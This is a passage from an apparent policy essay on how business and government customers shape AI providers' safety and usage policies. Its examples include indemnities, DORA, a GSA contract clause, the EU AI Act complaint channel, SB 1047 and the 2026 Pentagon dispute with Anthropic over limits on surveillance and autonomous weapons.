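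Providers have already accepted more liability to reassure business customers. In the second half of 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promised to defend business customers whom copyright owners sued over AI output, and Anthropic followed in January 2024. Microsoft said customers had been asking whether they could use its AI products without worrying about such claims. Its promise applied only if customers used the products' built-in content filters, which gave them a reason to keep a safeguard switched on. The promises did not require providers to pay authors for training material, and customers had no particular reason to ask for that.

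Government buyers have been able to insist on security checks. A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before the company could support classified projects. In June 2025, the government also authorised Claude for use at its highest levels of cloud security for unclassified information. Anthropic is unlikely to have gone through these checks without the prospect of government contracts, and any improvements to its security probably help its other customers too.

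Commercial buyers often ask for similar evidence from outside auditors. In January 2025 Anthropic obtained certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. A bank considering Claude can take the certificate as evidence that Anthropic has procedures for managing risk and follows them, but it learns much less about how Claude will behave when reading a loan file.

The law requires some customers to demand protective terms. American hospitals may not give a supplier patient data to handle for them unless it signs a contract to protect the data and report breaches. Since January 2025, a European Union regulation called DORA has required banks and insurers to put certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. If a service supports an important function, the contract must let the customer audit the supplier and must require the supplier to keep the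 service running for a transition period while the customer moves elsewhere. DORA does not name AI models, but hosted models probably fall within its broad definition of technology services.

Rules like DORA solve two of the problems that make it hard for customers to organise. No bank can drop the audit clause in return for a discount, because the law requires the clause. And since each bank is obeying a regulator, the banks do not need an agreement among themselves that could break competition law.

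Insurance could work in a similar way. An insurer that covers a hospital's AI mistakes has a reason to ask how the provider tests its model and to charge more if the testing is poor. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering businesses' losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. In January 2026 American insurers gained new standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. A customer without cover has more reason to choose a reliable model. But the insurer's contract is with the customer, so any pressure reaches the model provider only indirectly.

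#### The US government's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, has tried to use its purchasing power to influence AI suppliers more directly. In March 2026 it proposed a contract clause that would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* explains that this licence would have overridden vendors' safety policies. In its example, a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs would have had to promise that its model provider complied with the clause, even though the company had bought access through a standard API agreement it could not negotiate.

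Suppliers objected strongly to the draft. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares it with a revised version from June, which limited the licence to each contract's purposes. The revised version also prohibited training models on government data and required contractors to pass specific duties on to the model's developer, its host and the other firms involved. The document company would still have needed its provider's cooperation, but it would no longer have had to promise uses that the provider forbade. So a business may defend a provider's restrictions if it would otherwise have to break its contract with the provider or lose a sale.

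The contractors also won the kind of protection that AI customers want from providers. Under the June version, the government could charge a contractor for the cost of removing a system only after giving written notice of the problem and a chance to fix it. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the clause would take effect on 19 October with some changes that industry groups had requested. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause applies to new contracts, so it is too early to judge whether it has changed what providers do for everyone else.

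Procurement terms can also include demands that have little to do with safety. The June version required models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty, which most customers would welcome. It also barred contractors from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and officials of different administrations would surely disagree about what those are.

### The European right to complain

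The European Union's AI Act gives businesses a legal claim to information about the models they build on. Article 53 requires a model provider to prepare and update documentation for firms that want to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must help these firms understand what the model can and cannot do, and comply with their own duties under the Act. It must cover matters such as the provider's acceptable use policy, the form and size of the inputs the model accepts, and where its training data came from. Many open-weight models are exempt from this requirement.

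These duties began to apply in August 2025. They are most useful to a firm with legal duties of its own. A company that sells a hiring tool, for example, has to explain the tool's limits to employers, and it cannot do that if its provider will not explain the model's limits.

*Article 89* of the EU AI Act lets a firm that has built an AI system on someone else's model complain about the model provider to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, sets out the procedure. The firm emails the AI Office a form showing that it qualifies and describing the suspected breach. A hospital that only uses a finished product would probably not qualify, so it would have to persuade the product's maker to complain.

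A complaint can allege missing documents or breaches of the Act's rules on copyright, cybersecurity or reporting serious incidents. For the most advanced models, it can also allege that the provider failed to test for or reduce dangers to the public. Customers can use complaints to demand safer models, but not to contest prices, rate limits or lost access, which many of them care about most.

A small firm may hesitate to complain about the company that supplies its model, because it would risk its access to the model for little direct gain. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the complainant has to give its name, and that the model provider can get access to the file to defend itself. The Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the file. The provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide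 turnover, but the complainant does not receive the money.

The Commission handles complaints confidentially, so outsiders may not learn how many firms use the channel. The channel would probably be more useful if a trade association could complain for its members without naming them. Employees of a model provider can already report anonymously through a system the AI Office set up for whistleblowers.

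### Start-ups against SB 1047 and a slower pace

In June 2024, more than 100 start-ups joined Y Combinator in a letter opposing California's Senate Bill 1047, a safety bill that would have applied to AI providers but to very few of the start-ups themselves. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and, from 2026, hire independent auditors. The state could have sued these companies over serious harm.

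The start-ups mainly worried about their supply of models. They argued that the law should punish people who misuse a model rather than its developers, and that companies such as Meta might stop publishing open-weight models if they were held responsible for what other people did with them. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it was aimed at the largest developers. He also denied Y Combinator's claim that developers could go to jail for failing to predict misuse. The legislature amended the bill several times and passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

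An early version of SB 1047 would also have required developers of the largest models to publish uniform prices and forbidden unlawful discrimination in access. Start-ups' fear of losing good free models outweighed whatever appeal these rules had for them.

This episode is only moderate evidence of what organised customers would do, because Y Combinator is an investor and some of the start-ups were developing models themselves. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Many customers therefore wanted less regulation on this issue than one of their main providers was willing to accept.

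The same difference appeared in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development on a single Saturday, putting safety ahead of growth. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges alarmed some of the start-ups that buy models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

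A start-up often plans its product around a model that does not exist yet. For example, founders whose legal drafting tool makes too many mistakes to sell to large law firms may hire staff and raise money because they expect next year's model to be good enough. If that model arrives a year late, the company could go bankrupt. Its investors expect rapid growth, and may take slower progress in models to mean slower growth for every company built on them.

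Yet a slower pace would also save customers money. Suppose a company spends $250,000 on new prompts and tests for its app each time its provider retires a model. If models last two years instead of one, the company saves an average of $125,000 a year. It also has more time before the provider's next model can do the app's job by itself. A bank with a slow approval process might well prefer the slower pace. But if the next model would add $400,000 a year to the company's profit, waiting a year for it would cost more than the company saves.

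Customers can also use antitrust law to challenge slower development, as in the suit over the alleged slowdown agreement. Most of the people who might benefit from a slower pace are not customers with a claim for damages.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The best-documented attempt by a customer to loosen a provider's rules came from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under a looser usage policy than Anthropic gave businesses. By January 2026 that policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude.

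In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and let the military and its contractors use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to comply. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military work. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

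Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each limit. He said today's models were not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved, though such weapons might one day be vital. He objected to mass surveillance because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

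The Pentagon's spokesman, quoted by Common Dreams, said that Anthropic's position could jeopardise critical operations and that no company would dictate how the military made operational decisions. The second point is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's executives. It would be stronger if existing law clearly covered what AI makes possible, which Amodei disputed.

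Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth made the risk label official in early March. The Pentagon then took months to stop using Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's March order allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, and that in September officials expected to finish moving classified work by October. Meanwhile, the Pentagon added two of Anthropic's rivals to the AI portal its staff use (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

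#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, and judges disagreed about the labels. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one of them and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings people cannot inspect. Lin noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic despite portraying it as a saboteur, telling the company "we are very close here". Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

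On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one, for reasons described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The second law covers the risk that anyone might manipulate a product so that it fails, and the majority held that motive does not matter. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

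The dissenting judge thought the law was about secret sabotage, and Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to agree to the government's demands or risk the same label. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

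#### What the dispute shows about ordinary customers

The Pentagon's spending was too small to force Anthropic to give in. Their July 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, an average of at most $25 million a quarter, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue of about $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The government's leverage came from its legal power to shut Anthropic out of other business, which no association of start-ups has. Anthropic says the use of that power has cost it billions of dollars.

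Even so, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during negotiations, before Hegseth threatened it with the label. A large bank or software company could bargain in the same way for an exemption from a usage rule, and the public would probably never hear about it.

Other customers may have helped Anthropic keep the last two limits. An April order in the case, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, mentions evidence that Anthropic gained financially from its refusal. Amodei had told employees that people saw the company as heroes and that its app was number two in the App Store. He also said publicly that the label would not affect the vast majority of customers. A provider with many customers can afford to lose one that wants to use its models dangerously. Growth therefore makes it easier for Anthropic to keep a limit, although it also makes the company harder for start-ups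 to threaten.

ACT | The App Association, which represents app developers and has received much of its funding from Apple, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did four larger technology trade groups. They may have done so without supporting Anthropic's two limits, since any software company could fear a government that blacklists a supplier over contract terms.

Competition worked against the limits, because the easy switching that protects customers from high prices also lets them avoid a safety rule by moving to a provider without it. It is only partly known whether the Pentagon's other suppliers gave it more freedom. Documents that Biddle (2026) obtained for *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* show that the Pentagon wanted a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected those words and that the final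 contract does not contain them. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

A single provider can therefore refuse a use but usually cannot prevent it. Preventing it would take a law or a refusal by every provider with a good enough model. Providers could not safely agree to refuse together, for much the same reason that customers cannot agree on a boycott.

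### A duty to serve and a duty to give reasons

The Pentagon was in effect asking for a duty to serve, under which Anthropic would have had to supply Claude for any legal use. Some laws to protect AI customers could have a similar effect. Under a good-cause rule like New Jersey's, a provider could still drop a customer that broke a usage policy in its contract. But if Anthropic discovered that Claude was better at designing toxins than its tests had suggested, it might want to restrict chemistry questions for all customers. Under a rule like Wisconsin's, which also covers major changes to a dealer's competitive position, the maker of a chemistry app could argue that Anthropic needed good cause for the new limit. Anthropic might win, but it would have to decide whether to risk a lawsuit while the danger was still uncertain.

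An exception for illegal activity would not solve this. Most questions about toxins are legal, and Amodei says that some of the surveillance he refused to support is legal too. A neutrality rule is safer here because it would let a provider ban a use if the ban covered all similar customers. A legislature that prefers a good-cause rule could count a safety limit as good cause if the provider also applies it to its own products. An app could then challenge a limit that Anthropic imposed only on Anthropic's competitors.

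A duty to give reasons leaves the provider free to refuse. Anthropic had explained both of its limits to the Pentagon in emails weeks before the deadline, so such a duty would have added no burden. Similarly, *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded to the protest over Fable 5 by no longer hiding its limits, but kept them in place. The duty also makes false excuses riskier, because a provider that blames safety for dropping a competitor has to put that claim in writing, and an arbitrator or a journalist can later compare it with how the provider treated other customers.

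Explaining a refusal does not have to help attackers, because a provider can usually name the kind of request it refused without describing how it recognised the request.

### Which policies customers would change

| Likely effect of customer power | Provider policies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Poor documentation, sudden changes, weak data protection, exclusions of liability, hidden limits | Customers pay for these failures themselves |
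| Loosen | Refusals of lawful requests, usage rules, delayed releases, weaker public versions of a model | Customers lose sales, while others bear much of the harm |
| Leave alone | Safeguards during training, security of unreleased models, the provider's own use of its models in AI research | Most customers can't observe these and would not pay for a failure |

The evidence is strongest for the top row. Providers have accepted liability and security checks to win business, and few people outside these companies would object to better documentation. The middle row is less certain, because the Pentagon had unusual powers and the start-ups' letter against SB 1047 concerned a law, not a provider's own policy. Banks and hospitals could also resist loosening some restrictions, particularly where they would be liable for the result.

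Customers could press in different directions on the same policy. They have little reason to care how a provider guards an unreleased model, but they would object if it withheld the model for safety reasons while using it in its own products. Many would press for the model's release, and some of them would complain if it then failed. Customers could also disagree about human review. A start-up may want Anthropic to drop the rule that a qualified person must check medical advice, while a hospital whose doctors already check it would lose nothing if the rule stayed.

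Legislators can partly change what customers want by changing who pays for harm. In the filter example, if the app company had to carry $50 million of insurance at a premium that reflected the risk, it would support the filter, because it would save about $50,000 a year in premiums and lose $10,000 in sales. Requiring insurance would not work for a catastrophe too large for anyone to insure, so the public can't rely on customers to demand protection against the worst outcomes.
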